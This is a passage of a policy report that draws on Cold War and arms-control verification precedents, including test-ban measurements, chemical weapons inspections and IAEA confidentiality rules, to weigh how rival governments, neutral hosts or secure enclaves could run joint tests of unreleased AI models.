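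| Chemical Weapons Convention, since 1997 | Access to chemical plants | Unrelated papers and equipment | A Russian attempt to hack the inspectors' headquarters | Continued routine inspections |

### Measuring a rival's nuclear test

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The two countries disagreed about how to check the limit, so neither ratified the treaty for years. In 1987, specialists from their weapons laboratories joined diplomats in Geneva, and the two governments agreed to try out their measurement methods on real explosions, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Both sides measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

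The American method, CORRTEX, uses a cable in a narrow hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, starting at the point nearest the explosion, and electrical pulses measure how quickly the cable shortens. A larger explosion drives the shock wave faster, so the measurements show its size.

A cable that close can also pick up signals from the bomb itself, and their timing might reveal something about its design. The two governments dealt with this in a protocol they added to the treaty in 1990, after the experiment. The text, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, puts the cable about 11 metres from the hole containing the bomb and sets strict rules for the visitors:

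- **Signals.** The host supplies a device for each cable that cuts off any signal unrelated to the size of the explosion. Both sides approve the type of device and can test it beforehand, but only the host controls it during the explosion.
- **Photographs.** The host's staff take the pictures, normally with the host's own cameras. The visitors choose what to photograph from an agreed list and can ask for another picture if the first is inadequate.
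- **Data.** The visitors make two identical copies of their recordings. The host picks one, and the visitors keep the other and nothing else.
- **Equipment.** The visitors provide a diagram of their equipment, and the host can reject changes that threaten its security. Both sides put seals on the recording cabin whenever the visitors leave it.

These rules protect the host without letting it choose the result. The visitors can't hide extra data in their own copy, for example, because they don't know which copy the host will take. Testers of an AI model could take their transcripts with them under similar rules.

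The White House said the experiment had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). It had an interest in saying so, because it preferred CORRTEX and wanted the Soviet Union to accept its routine use. The Soviet Union's acceptance of detailed rules for this kind of measurement is better evidence that it could tolerate the risk. The treaty was ratified on 11 December 1990, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls it the first agreement by the two countries to share data from their nuclear testing programmes.

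Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, not the measuring procedures. A security officer might have worried more about those conversations than about the cable, because no device could cut them off. The meetings led to much closer cooperation between the two countries' laboratories in the 1990s.

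### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries. Bucknall and colleagues point out that early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech in 1962.

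Later attempts to share such technology went less well. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares them in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that engineers can explain a simple lock in general terms, but sharing more complex safety technology requires practical help, which is hard to give without trust between the scientists. RAND similarly concludes that a lack of earlier contact made it harder to cooperate with China and Pakistan, even when circumstances favoured sharing.

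*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes a 1982 visit to China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur by Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Agnew's hosts asked for help with PALs, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and he took the request to Washington. The scientists were willing to talk, but Department of Energy officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow it. That reading was doubtful, because the treaty's ban on assistance concerns countries without nuclear weapons, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China might have got help from Russia instead.

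RAND reports that American policymakers feared better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at a higher state of readiness. The locks could then have made a nuclear war more likely, even while making the weapons safer.

RAND sees the same danger in helping China make its AI safer, because armed forces are more likely to use a system they can control. AI safety methods are also harder than nuclear ones to separate from the technology they protect. Training a model on human ratings of its answers can make it both safer and more useful, whereas a coded lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The same training can also make the model follow Communist Party ideology more reliably. RAND therefore prefers talks, on subjects such as incident reporting, to technical help. Its argument applies less to a joint test that only measures a model, unless the testers bring techniques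 that the host can reuse.

### Laboratory visits and the Cox Report

Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and was closely involved in the exchanges with China. His account shows that the Americans were collecting intelligence too. Agnew brought rock samples home from Lop Nur for Los Alamos to analyse, because knowing the rock helps scientists judge the size of an explosion from its seismic waves. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 were associated with foreign intelligence analysis. The Chinese hosts knew that only the other two were full weapons scientists, but gave the group extraordinary access.

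Both governments still kept secrets. The Americans refused a Chinese request to see the Nevada test site in return. When Hecker toured China's main weapons laboratory in October 1994, its director did not tell the visitors that the laboratory was carrying out a nuclear test at Lop Nur that week.

The two countries' weapons laboratories then set up a formal programme. Hecker wanted it to include basic science and the safety of nuclear weapons, but the US government limited it mainly to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and keeping nuclear material secure. Officials from six American agencies oversaw the contacts. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998, American and Chinese specialists demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing.

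These limits reduced the risk, but they also made the Chinese weapons scientists less interested. Hu Side, a former head of their academy, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on securing nuclear material and related tasks. Most of the others were more interested in the basic science that Washington had excluded. Joint AI testing could have the same problem if governments allow only subjects that neither side's leading researchers care about.

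The espionage case began elsewhere, in 1995, when a Chinese informant approached the CIA in Taiwan with evidence that China had information on seven American warheads, including detailed information on the submarine-launched W88. In 1998, the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate American companies that had launched satellites on Chinese rockets. The committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories that October. It concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons.

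In March 1999, The New York Times reported on a suspected breach at Los Alamos. Two days later, the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors accused him of moving large amounts of restricted data to an easily accessible computer, but never charged him with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information and received an apology from the judge. Hecker thinks the plea understated "egregious security violations", but says nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

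Scholars at Stanford University found that the Cox Report got some facts wrong and made alarming claims without giving readers enough evidence to judge how much China had learned from spying and how much from open sources. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the director of central intelligence, took the theft more seriously, concluding that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons programme. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. It saw no sign yet that the stolen information had improved China's deployed forces, and it warned against abandoning scientific contacts.

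Hecker isn't a neutral witness, because he had run the accused laboratory, supported the exchanges, and later joined the Stanford centre where the critics worked. The panel is harder to dismiss because it confirmed the espionage and still defended contact. The workshops and joint projects can't have been the source of what the informant brought to the CIA, because he approached the agency in 1995, before they took place. But scientists had been visiting each other's laboratories since the 1970s, and a leak during one of those earlier visits can't be ruled out on the dates alone.

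The exchanges may have taught China something valuable even if they leaked no warhead secrets. Hecker believes the Chinese visitors mainly wanted to understand how American laboratories chose problems, trained scientists and combined basic research with weapons work. None of that was classified. A delegation visiting an AI company could learn similar things about how the company runs its research.

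The scandal ended the programme. American officials and members of Congress discouraged further contact, and China broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. In 2004, Hu told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation, but the Chinese general in charge demanded a letter stating that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration could agree only that it was legal. The report had also humiliated Chinese weapons scientists, whose families suspected that their achievements were stolen.

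Some work continued through civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for instance, the United States and China improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. But the Americans lost one of their few ways to learn about China's weapons laboratories, while Russia's laboratories kept working with them. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, rivalry has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security as well. In July 2026, NTI hosted an unofficial meeting with Chinese experts at a training centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier (NTI, 2026).

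### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure Iraq complied. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed experts from member governments and used photographs from an American U-2 spy plane.

Iraq often moved documents and equipment before the inspectors arrived. To find out how, UNSCOM began listening to Iraqi communications. But some of the units that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so anyone listening for information about the weapons could also learn about his security. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq. In March, Barton Gellman of the Washington Post reported that American agents had hidden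 their own listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. According to his sources, they used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling the commission's leaders.

Most of this evidence came from unnamed officials, but Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use the inspections for their own purposes, including to learn where Saddam was. Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, often as an excuse to obstruct them. Iraq did have something to hide, but the evidence suggests its accusation had some basis.

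UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors in December 1998, just before American and British forces bombed Iraq, and Iraq didn't let UN inspectors return until November 2002. By then, a new UN commission had replaced UNSCOM. It employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them, and its head, Hans Blix, accepted information from intelligence agencies but refused to give them information in return.

Of the five cases, Iraq most strongly supports the fear that testers will be spies, and Coe and Vaynman's theory that inspections can help a rival attack. It also shows that international staff and a UN mandate don't guarantee independence. But Iraq had lost a war and had little say over the inspectors' equipment, whereas the Soviet Union could examine every American device before it went near a bomb. Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept Iraq's terms for an AI test. A host that provides the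 computers and network connection and checks the testers' software would also be much harder to bug.

### Covered equipment at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and sends international inspectors to both military sites and private factories. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection at almost any site. The host could have good reasons to keep inspectors from seeing everything there, since the site might contain an unrelated military project or a valuable manufacturing process.

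The convention addresses this through managed access. The host must let inspectors check whether it is breaking the treaty, but may hide anything unrelated to that question. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. If it has many sensitive buildings, it can let the inspectors choose some at random to inspect. It can also limit sample analysis to testing for chemicals relevant to the treaty.

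A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way. For example, a company that won't let them see a control panel because its settings would reveal the recipe for a new drug might let them test the waste from the process instead. Without this duty, managed access would give a cheater an easy excuse to hide evidence.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host take up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to admit them to a challenged site. It would be hard to clean a chemical plant completely in that time, but easy to delete a computer file. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the procedure for the hardest disputes remained untried. Routine inspections under the convention have a much longer record and haven't caused a scandal comparable to UNSCOM's.

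Governments still took precautions. In the 1998 law that put the convention into effect, Congress prohibited inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States. The inspectors' own files need protection too. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car near the inspectorate's headquarters in The Hague. An international body that collected several countries' AI test results would be a target for the same kind of spying.

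### Coarse cameras and yes-or-no answers

Another way to protect a host is to limit what the instruments can record. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The treaty limited ordinary cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to study the tank closely. Bucknall and colleagues note that the host could inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or insist on supplying its own aircraft.

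Limiting a sensor's resolution doesn't control how a government uses the pictures. When the United States announced in 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Russia appeared to be using the images to help target American and European infrastructure. Russia left as well in 2021. An agreement may therefore protect the details it was designed to protect and still fail because one side objects to how the other uses the information it can collect.

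An information barrier shows the inspector even less. To check that a container holds a nuclear warhead, a detector might measure the radiation from it and estimate how much plutonium is inside. The exact amount is secret, so a computer in a sealed box compares the estimate with an agreed minimum and turns on a green or red light, which is all the inspector sees.

The inspector must be allowed to ask only the agreed question. If the secret amount could be anything up to 10 kilograms, and the inspector could choose a new minimum after each answer, ten answers would narrow it down to within about 10 grams, because each answer halves the remaining range.

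Both sides also have to trust the box. The host worries that the box might store or transmit the measurement, and the inspector worries that the host might have rigged the light. They can build several identical boxes together and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. The box that measured the warhead then stays with the host.

A newer method avoids recording the secret. Alexander Glaser and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2014, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes their description. Neutrons pass through the object into a set of detectors. Suppose a real warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 700 to another. The host secretly loads 700 counts into the first and 300 into the second beforehand, so both finish at 1,000. The inspector sees only the same total on every detector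 if the warhead is real, but uneven totals if it is fake.

The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the suspect object and which on a warhead already known to be real. A host that has prepared one set for a fake will be caught half the time. If they repeat the procedure ten times, the chance of cheating undetected falls to about one in a thousand. Glaser and colleagues based their 2014 results on calculations. The method also requires a warhead that the inspector already trusts.

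Allies can test such methods before rivals have to rely on them. Under a 1958 agreement, the United States and Britain can exchange classified nuclear information, and the U.S. Department of Energy (2017) reports that they have tried out verification techniques on actual warheads. If a technique reveals a secret by mistake, only an ally that is allowed to have it learns it. The American and British AI institutes could likewise try out safeguards meant for a test with China.

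### What is different about AI?

Measuring a warhead from outside doesn't help an inspector build one, and even a spy with the full design would still need plutonium, specialised factories and skilled workers. By contrast, a copy of an AI model's weights is the working product, and even the model's answers can help train another model.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons. The test ban treaty took 16 years to ratify, and its protocol requires at least 200 days' notice before a test that the other side may measure. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 12 weeks after Mythos 5. If governments needed 200 days to prepare each joint test, they would be testing models that had already been replaced. Agreed instruments would also go out of date as elicitation improved. But this speed makes some leaks less harmful, because a model's scores lose their value much sooner than a warhead design,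 which can stay sensitive for decades.

Finally, governments owned the bombs and controlled the weapons laboratories, so they could decide what to show, but the leading American AI models belong to private companies. A company that agreed to a joint test would risk its trade secrets, while much of the benefit would go to the public and its competitors. A government can offer to pay for the test or threaten to require it, but it may not know which details the company most needs to protect.

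The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent because it covers private plants. American chemical manufacturers helped negotiators work out inspection rules that would protect their trade secrets, and then supported the treaty. The manufacturers made thousands of products and could hide an unrelated process while inspectors checked the rest of the plant. An AI company, by contrast, may have only one or two leading models, and the model the testers want to examine is usually its most valuable secret.

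## Could a neutral country or body run the tests?

With a neutral tester, neither government would have to give the other's officials access to its models or test questions. But the tester would learn both sides' secrets, so it would need at least as much protection as either side's own institute. Singapore is the strongest candidate because it already tests published models with other countries and brings American and Chinese researchers together. No neutral body appears to have tested unreleased models from both the United States and China.

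### Three ways to arrange a test

Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each have an unreleased model, and both governments want to know whether either model could break into a hospital's network unaided.

If Singapore's institute ran the test, each developer could keep its model on its own servers and give a few named Singaporean staff query access. The staff would write the tasks themselves, because questions from either government would show what that government worries about. The staff would also read all the answers, and each developer could record the questions its own model received. Both governments would get the same short report on how many tasks each model completed and under what conditions, and each developer would get a private list of its model's faults. Washington and Beijing would have to trust that Singapore's own government didn't ask to see anything beyond the shared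 report.

An international agency would need a treaty first. Governments would agree on which abilities to test and which results should cause alarm, and experts from several countries would write the tasks. Each developer might then send an encrypted copy of its model to a data centre that both governments had inspected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a centre where neither the model nor the tests could leak and the developer couldn't fake the results. Staff might have little contact with the outside world. The paper estimates that this would take one to six years.

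The agency's staff would read the answers and tell its governing board only whether each model had crossed the agreed line. The board could order a second test, which Singapore couldn't do. But its members would probably want to see the evidence before accusing anyone, and every extra reader could leak it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves open how such an agency would divide power between countries and handle disputes.

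A private company or a university could run the tests under a contract instead of a treaty. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes outside audits of leading developers, and two developers from rival countries could in principle hire the same auditor. The auditor's staff would visit each developer, run their own tasks on the developer's computers and leave the transcripts there. The contract would specify what the governments could read, perhaps a one-page summary from which the developer could remove trade secrets but not bad results. This arrangement would probably be the quickest to set up, but either developer could refuse to renew the contract after an embarrassing test. The auditor's home government might also demand its files, so Beijing would have little more reason to trust an American auditor than to trust CAISI.

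In all three cases, somebody has to act on a bad result. Asia Society finds that expertise in model testing and the authority to act often belong to different officials. CAISI can't stop a company from releasing a model, and China has no clearly empowered body for evaluating the risks of its most advanced models. A neutral tester might therefore give an accurate warning to two offices that could do little about it.

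### Who could do it now?

| Candidate | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A testing institute, experience of joint tests, meetings of American and Chinese researchers | Access to unreleased models from both countries |
| Switzerland | A meeting place for governments and experts | A testing body that both governments accept |
| An international AI agency | Proposals and draft treaties | The agency, its staff and its computers |
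| World AI Cooperation Organization | A founding agreement and plans for training | American participation and a known testing programme |

Singapore co-leads the Network's work on testing, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, a statement by its digital ministry. The ministry also announced a pilot to connect specialist testing firms with companies that use AI. In May 2026, Singapore hosted its second international scientific meeting on AI safety. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting paper, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and the Chinese government think tank CAICT. The paper's priorities include secure access for independent evaluators, but it is a research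 agenda, not a plan for joint tests.

Singapore's government seems to want the role. *Singapore's AI ambitions*, by the Economic Development Board, describes the country's hope of becoming "a kind of digital Switzerland" that both blocs trust. In September 2026, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said that countries could find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

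But both powers can put pressure on Singapore. Chinese regulators decided that they still had jurisdiction over Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots that had become a Singaporean company, because it had kept part of its business in China (Fortune, 2026). The American order of June 2026 against foreign access to Anthropic's newest models showed that Singapore could lose access to them. On 1 December, CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* (2026) reported that the American official Jacob Helberg was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation on new export control rules. His praise might reassure an American developer, but a Chinese developer could reasonably ask whose rules Singapore would follow in a dispute.

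Switzerland has more experience hosting diplomats than testing advanced models. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In 2026, the city hosted a UN conference on AI, security and ethics, where Brookings interviewed R. David Edelman for *From Geneva* (2026) about his seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security.

The neutral setting did not make the 2024 talks productive. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts but China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion turned to politics and trade. Asia Society says that generalists conducted the talks, without the institutions that could evaluate models. The two accounts differ on the American delegation, but both suggest that the choice of participants mattered more than the location.

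*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the Network and the AI summits. Trial inspections of data centres would begin only in the fifth phase. The paper notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took 13 years after its founding to settle its model inspection agreement. It also considers an AI agency of American allies more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to chip export controls and fear of Chinese espionage. An agency without China could test its members' models, but it couldn't be a neutral tester between the two rivals.

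China has meanwhile founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Belarus, Brazil and Cuba, signed the agreement for it on 16 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that it is based in Shanghai and operates outside the UN system. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy highlights its offer of 5,000 training places for developing countries. The organisation could help spread testing skills, but Washington would hardly consider it neutral.

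### An East-West institute in Austria

During the Cold War, American and Soviet researchers worked together at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Laxenburg, near Vienna. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) traces the institute to a 1966 initiative by President Lyndon Johnson. Scientific organisations from twelve countries founded it in 1972 to study shared problems such as energy and pollution, and they excluded military subjects. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to pay a third of the budget. The Americans chose the director, the Soviets chose the chairman of the council, and each bloc could in effect veto the council's decisions.

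The founders designed the institute partly to discourage spies. The director controlled hiring, which made it harder for a government to place an agent. The institute also did no confidential research, so there were no secrets to find. Its first director, Howard Raiffa, never locked his office. Staff still suspected several colleagues from both blocs of working for intelligence services. McDonald, who worked at the institute, thinks the suspected Soviet and East European agents were probably there mostly to watch their own countrymen.

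In 1981, the British magazine *Now!* linked Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official responsible for the institute's external relations, to spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it, but resigned immediately and went home. If the story was true, the institute was used as a base for spying elsewhere even though it had no secrets of its own.

The American government stopped funding the institute after 1982, and officials gave different reasons. In October 1981, the director of the National Science Foundation, the agency that paid the American share, blamed a tight budget and other priorities. His memo, *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA* (National Science Foundation, 1981), also mentions an earlier classified memo on the subject from a "Dr. Allen", probably Richard Allen, the national security adviser.

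President Reagan gave a longer list of reasons in a March 1982 letter to the Austrian chancellor, included in the Reagan Library's *International Institute for Applied System Analysis* (1986). He mentioned the budget, the espionage case and the repression in Poland. He also complained that the Soviet bloc used the institute to reach Western scientists, techniques and data banks without offering anything comparable. The spying allegation was therefore only one of several reasons for the decision.

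There is little public evidence that the institute itself was a centre of espionage. The National Academy of Sciences, which held the American membership, reviewed classified documents and still wanted to remain a member. Congress doubted that anyone had fully evaluated the evidence. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows called the charge that the institute sheltered Soviet spies "laughable".

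Reagan's complaint about unequal access is harder to dismiss, because it didn't depend on theft. A 1986 intelligence review in the same collection warned that Soviet researchers might gain access to supercomputers and that some of the modelling could have military uses. It concluded that the institute's organisation gave the United States no way to prevent this, but that American researchers might gain something in theoretical mathematics. Washington or Beijing could make the same complaint about an AI institute if visiting testers took elicitation techniques home.

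The institute survived the loss of American funding because its members weren't governments. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private society, took over the American membership in January 1983 and raised $1.15 million that year, 57% of the American dues. Britain's Royal Society left, and the Soviet Union nearly did. The Academy raised private money for a decade, according to its *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*. In late 1989, American officials concluded that they no longer had a security reason to stay out.

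The institute is an encouraging precedent for joint research on testing methods, which can be public. It is a much weaker precedent for testing unreleased models, because the testers would have to keep secrets.

### How does the atomic agency handle secrets?

The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors therefore learn industrial secrets and details that could help an attacker. Under safeguards rules reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), staff may share confidential information only with the director general and with colleagues who need it for their work.

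Iran's agreement with the agency adds two rules that would suit AI tests. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If Iran considers a design particularly sensitive, the inspectors must be prepared to examine it in Iran instead of receiving a copy. AI testers could likewise read a developer's notes at its offices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the agency's confidentiality clause as a precedent.

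Iran has complained for years that the agency breaks these rules. In its letter in IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran objects that Western media obtained confidential reports before the agency's board had met. It says more than 1,000 people, including some who no longer worked at their country's mission, could open such reports on a website for member states. It also accuses former officials of revealing what they knew, and suggests a commission like the chemical weapons inspectorate's to settle disputes over confidentiality.

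Iran had an obvious interest in keeping its nuclear programme out of the news, so its account calls for some caution. But the Carnegie Endowment (2012) had raised a related concern nine years earlier, after someone leaked a graph to the Associated Press. It warned that careless handling of information from outside sources would seriously damage the agency's credibility. Most of Iran's complaints concern what happened to the reports after the inspectors wrote them. A neutral AI tester could reduce that risk by writing shorter reports and sending them to fewer people.

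The agency has also accused Iran of spying on it. In June 2025, its director general, Rafael Grossi, said Iran had secretly obtained and analysed confidential agency documents several years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reports that unnamed sources in Iran claimed the agency had secretly passed Iranian communications to Israel. Grossi's accusation has better support, because the agency told its members in a formal report that it had "conclusive evidence".

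Governments can also misuse a neutral inspector by feeding it selected information. In *IAEA safeguards under pressure*, Gevorgyan (2026) interviews Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official. Rauf says that governments supplying intelligence often insist on anonymity. A tip can prompt the agency to ask questions, but it needs other evidence before going further. An AI tester would need a similar rule in case one government claimed that the other was hiding a stronger model.

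### Could a neutral tester protect itself?

An institute that tested both countries' unreleased models would hold information about the weaknesses of both. Background checks on staff would help to keep spies out, but letting Washington and Beijing choose the staff would bring back the problem that a neutral institute is meant to solve. As a compromise in IIASA's early years, the Soviet member organisation proposed candidates, and Howard Raiffa, the institute's first director, could reject them all. The organisation could then propose more. An AI institute could go further by hiring mostly from third countries and having the host do the background checks.

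Splitting custody of the test materials limits what one spy can take. The developers could keep the model weights, the institute could keep the questions, and nobody could reopen the transcripts without both governments' consent. The institute would encrypt the transcripts and split the key into two parts. A real key would be much longer, but if it were 58, the institute might give Washington 83, chosen at random, and Beijing 75. These add up to 158, and the last two digits are the key. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key, because it is consistent with every possibility from 00 to 99. The institute would then have to destroy its own copy of the key. Splitting the key protects the stored transcripts, but it can't stop staff from remembering what they read.

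Neutral computers may be harder to find than neutral staff. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. If the institute rented American servers to run a Chinese model, Beijing would have to trust the American company that operated them. Owning the building that housed the servers wouldn't necessarily solve this. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* finds that American partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates vary widely in how much operational control the United States keeps.

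Malaysia's policy of neutrality includes buying chips from both Nvidia and Huawei, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026). A host with both could run each country's model on that country's chips. But the institute needs powerful computers only if it holds the models' weights. If the developers run their own models and the testers send queries, much more modest equipment is enough.

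A small host may also struggle to find people who can test the most advanced models well. When IIASA's planners asked Western academics where they would be willing to work, Vienna ranked very low. The institute still recruited leading researchers, including the mathematician George Dantzig, by offering interesting problems and fixed-term contracts. An AI institute could also borrow specialists from other governments, but the UN inspections in Iraq showed that this is risky.

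Export law is a more immediate obstacle. The June order made no exception for British testers, so it probably wouldn't have made one for Singaporean testers either. Testing at the developer's own offices would keep the weights in the country and leave the visitors with no copy to lose. But the visitors might still need a licence under the American rule on deemed exports. It would be safer to license named testers before the work began, with licences that lasted long enough to finish the test and check any surprising results.

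*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that international inspectors could also watch the developer's researchers run the tests. That would be better than relying on the developer's own report, though the inspectors might not notice if the developer had substituted a weaker model.

Better technical checks could eventually make the choice of host less important. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues for tests that outsiders can repeat and for cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) attributes part of Singapore's influence to outsiders' inability to check AI systems themselves, so that influence would weaken if Dong's methods worked. But Dong acknowledges that the methods are at an early stage. Until they improve, both governments would have to rely heavily on the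 host's reputation.

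## Can a rival test a model without seeing inside it?

Two governments could rely less on a host's reputation if a computer enforced the rules of the test. The developer would keep its weights secret and the tester its questions (since a question about weapons or networks can reveal what a government knows), and both would still trust the score. A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer, can come close to this today, and Google has used one to test a commercial model on other organisations' secret questions. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of special chips, but it hides only the model, and the largest models in published examples are smaller than the leading ones.

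### A test inside a secure enclave

An enclave runs a program without revealing the program's contents to whoever operates the machine. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that the chip creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. An administrator who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

Even with encryption, the program inside the enclave might send the tester's questions to the developer, so the chip must also show outsiders which program it is running. This step is called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a report containing digital fingerprints of the software it has loaded. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

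Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organisations that don't trust each other could use these features. Slightly simplified, the test has six steps:

1. Both sides inspect the public software that will control the enclave. Each can build it from the source code and calculate the fingerprints it should have.
2. One side starts the enclave, usually at a cloud company. It can switch the enclave off, but has no other special power over it.
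3. Each side asks the chip for a signed report and compares the fingerprints. The request includes a fresh random number that the chip must sign too, so nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The developer sends in its encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The tester sends in its encrypted questions and the code that grades the answers.
5. Each side reads the other's code and approves it. The enclave won't run anything that only one side has approved.
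6. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed result to the agreed people, and shuts down.

The fifth step is awkward because the code that runs a model can reveal how the developer designed it. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of its code. Software would then check that the hidden parts use only agreed functions, such as addition and multiplication, that cannot send data out. The tester could hide parts of its grading code in the same way.

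### What have the pilots protected?

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with staff from the British institute and Anthropic on a first pilot that used no secret model or data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The tester could see the model's full design, which a developer would normally want to hide.

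Two years later, Google DeepMind protected real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced on 27 August that outside organisations had tested a Gemini Flash Lite model, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, without showing Google their questions. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons that no model had processed, covering dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the model's responses.

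The participants still had to trust Google in several ways. Trask and colleagues report that replacing all of Google's private code with open code would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and a Google service signed and checked the attestation report. That may be acceptable between Google and its chosen partners, but a Chinese government tester would have to trust Google not to read its questions, which the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary.

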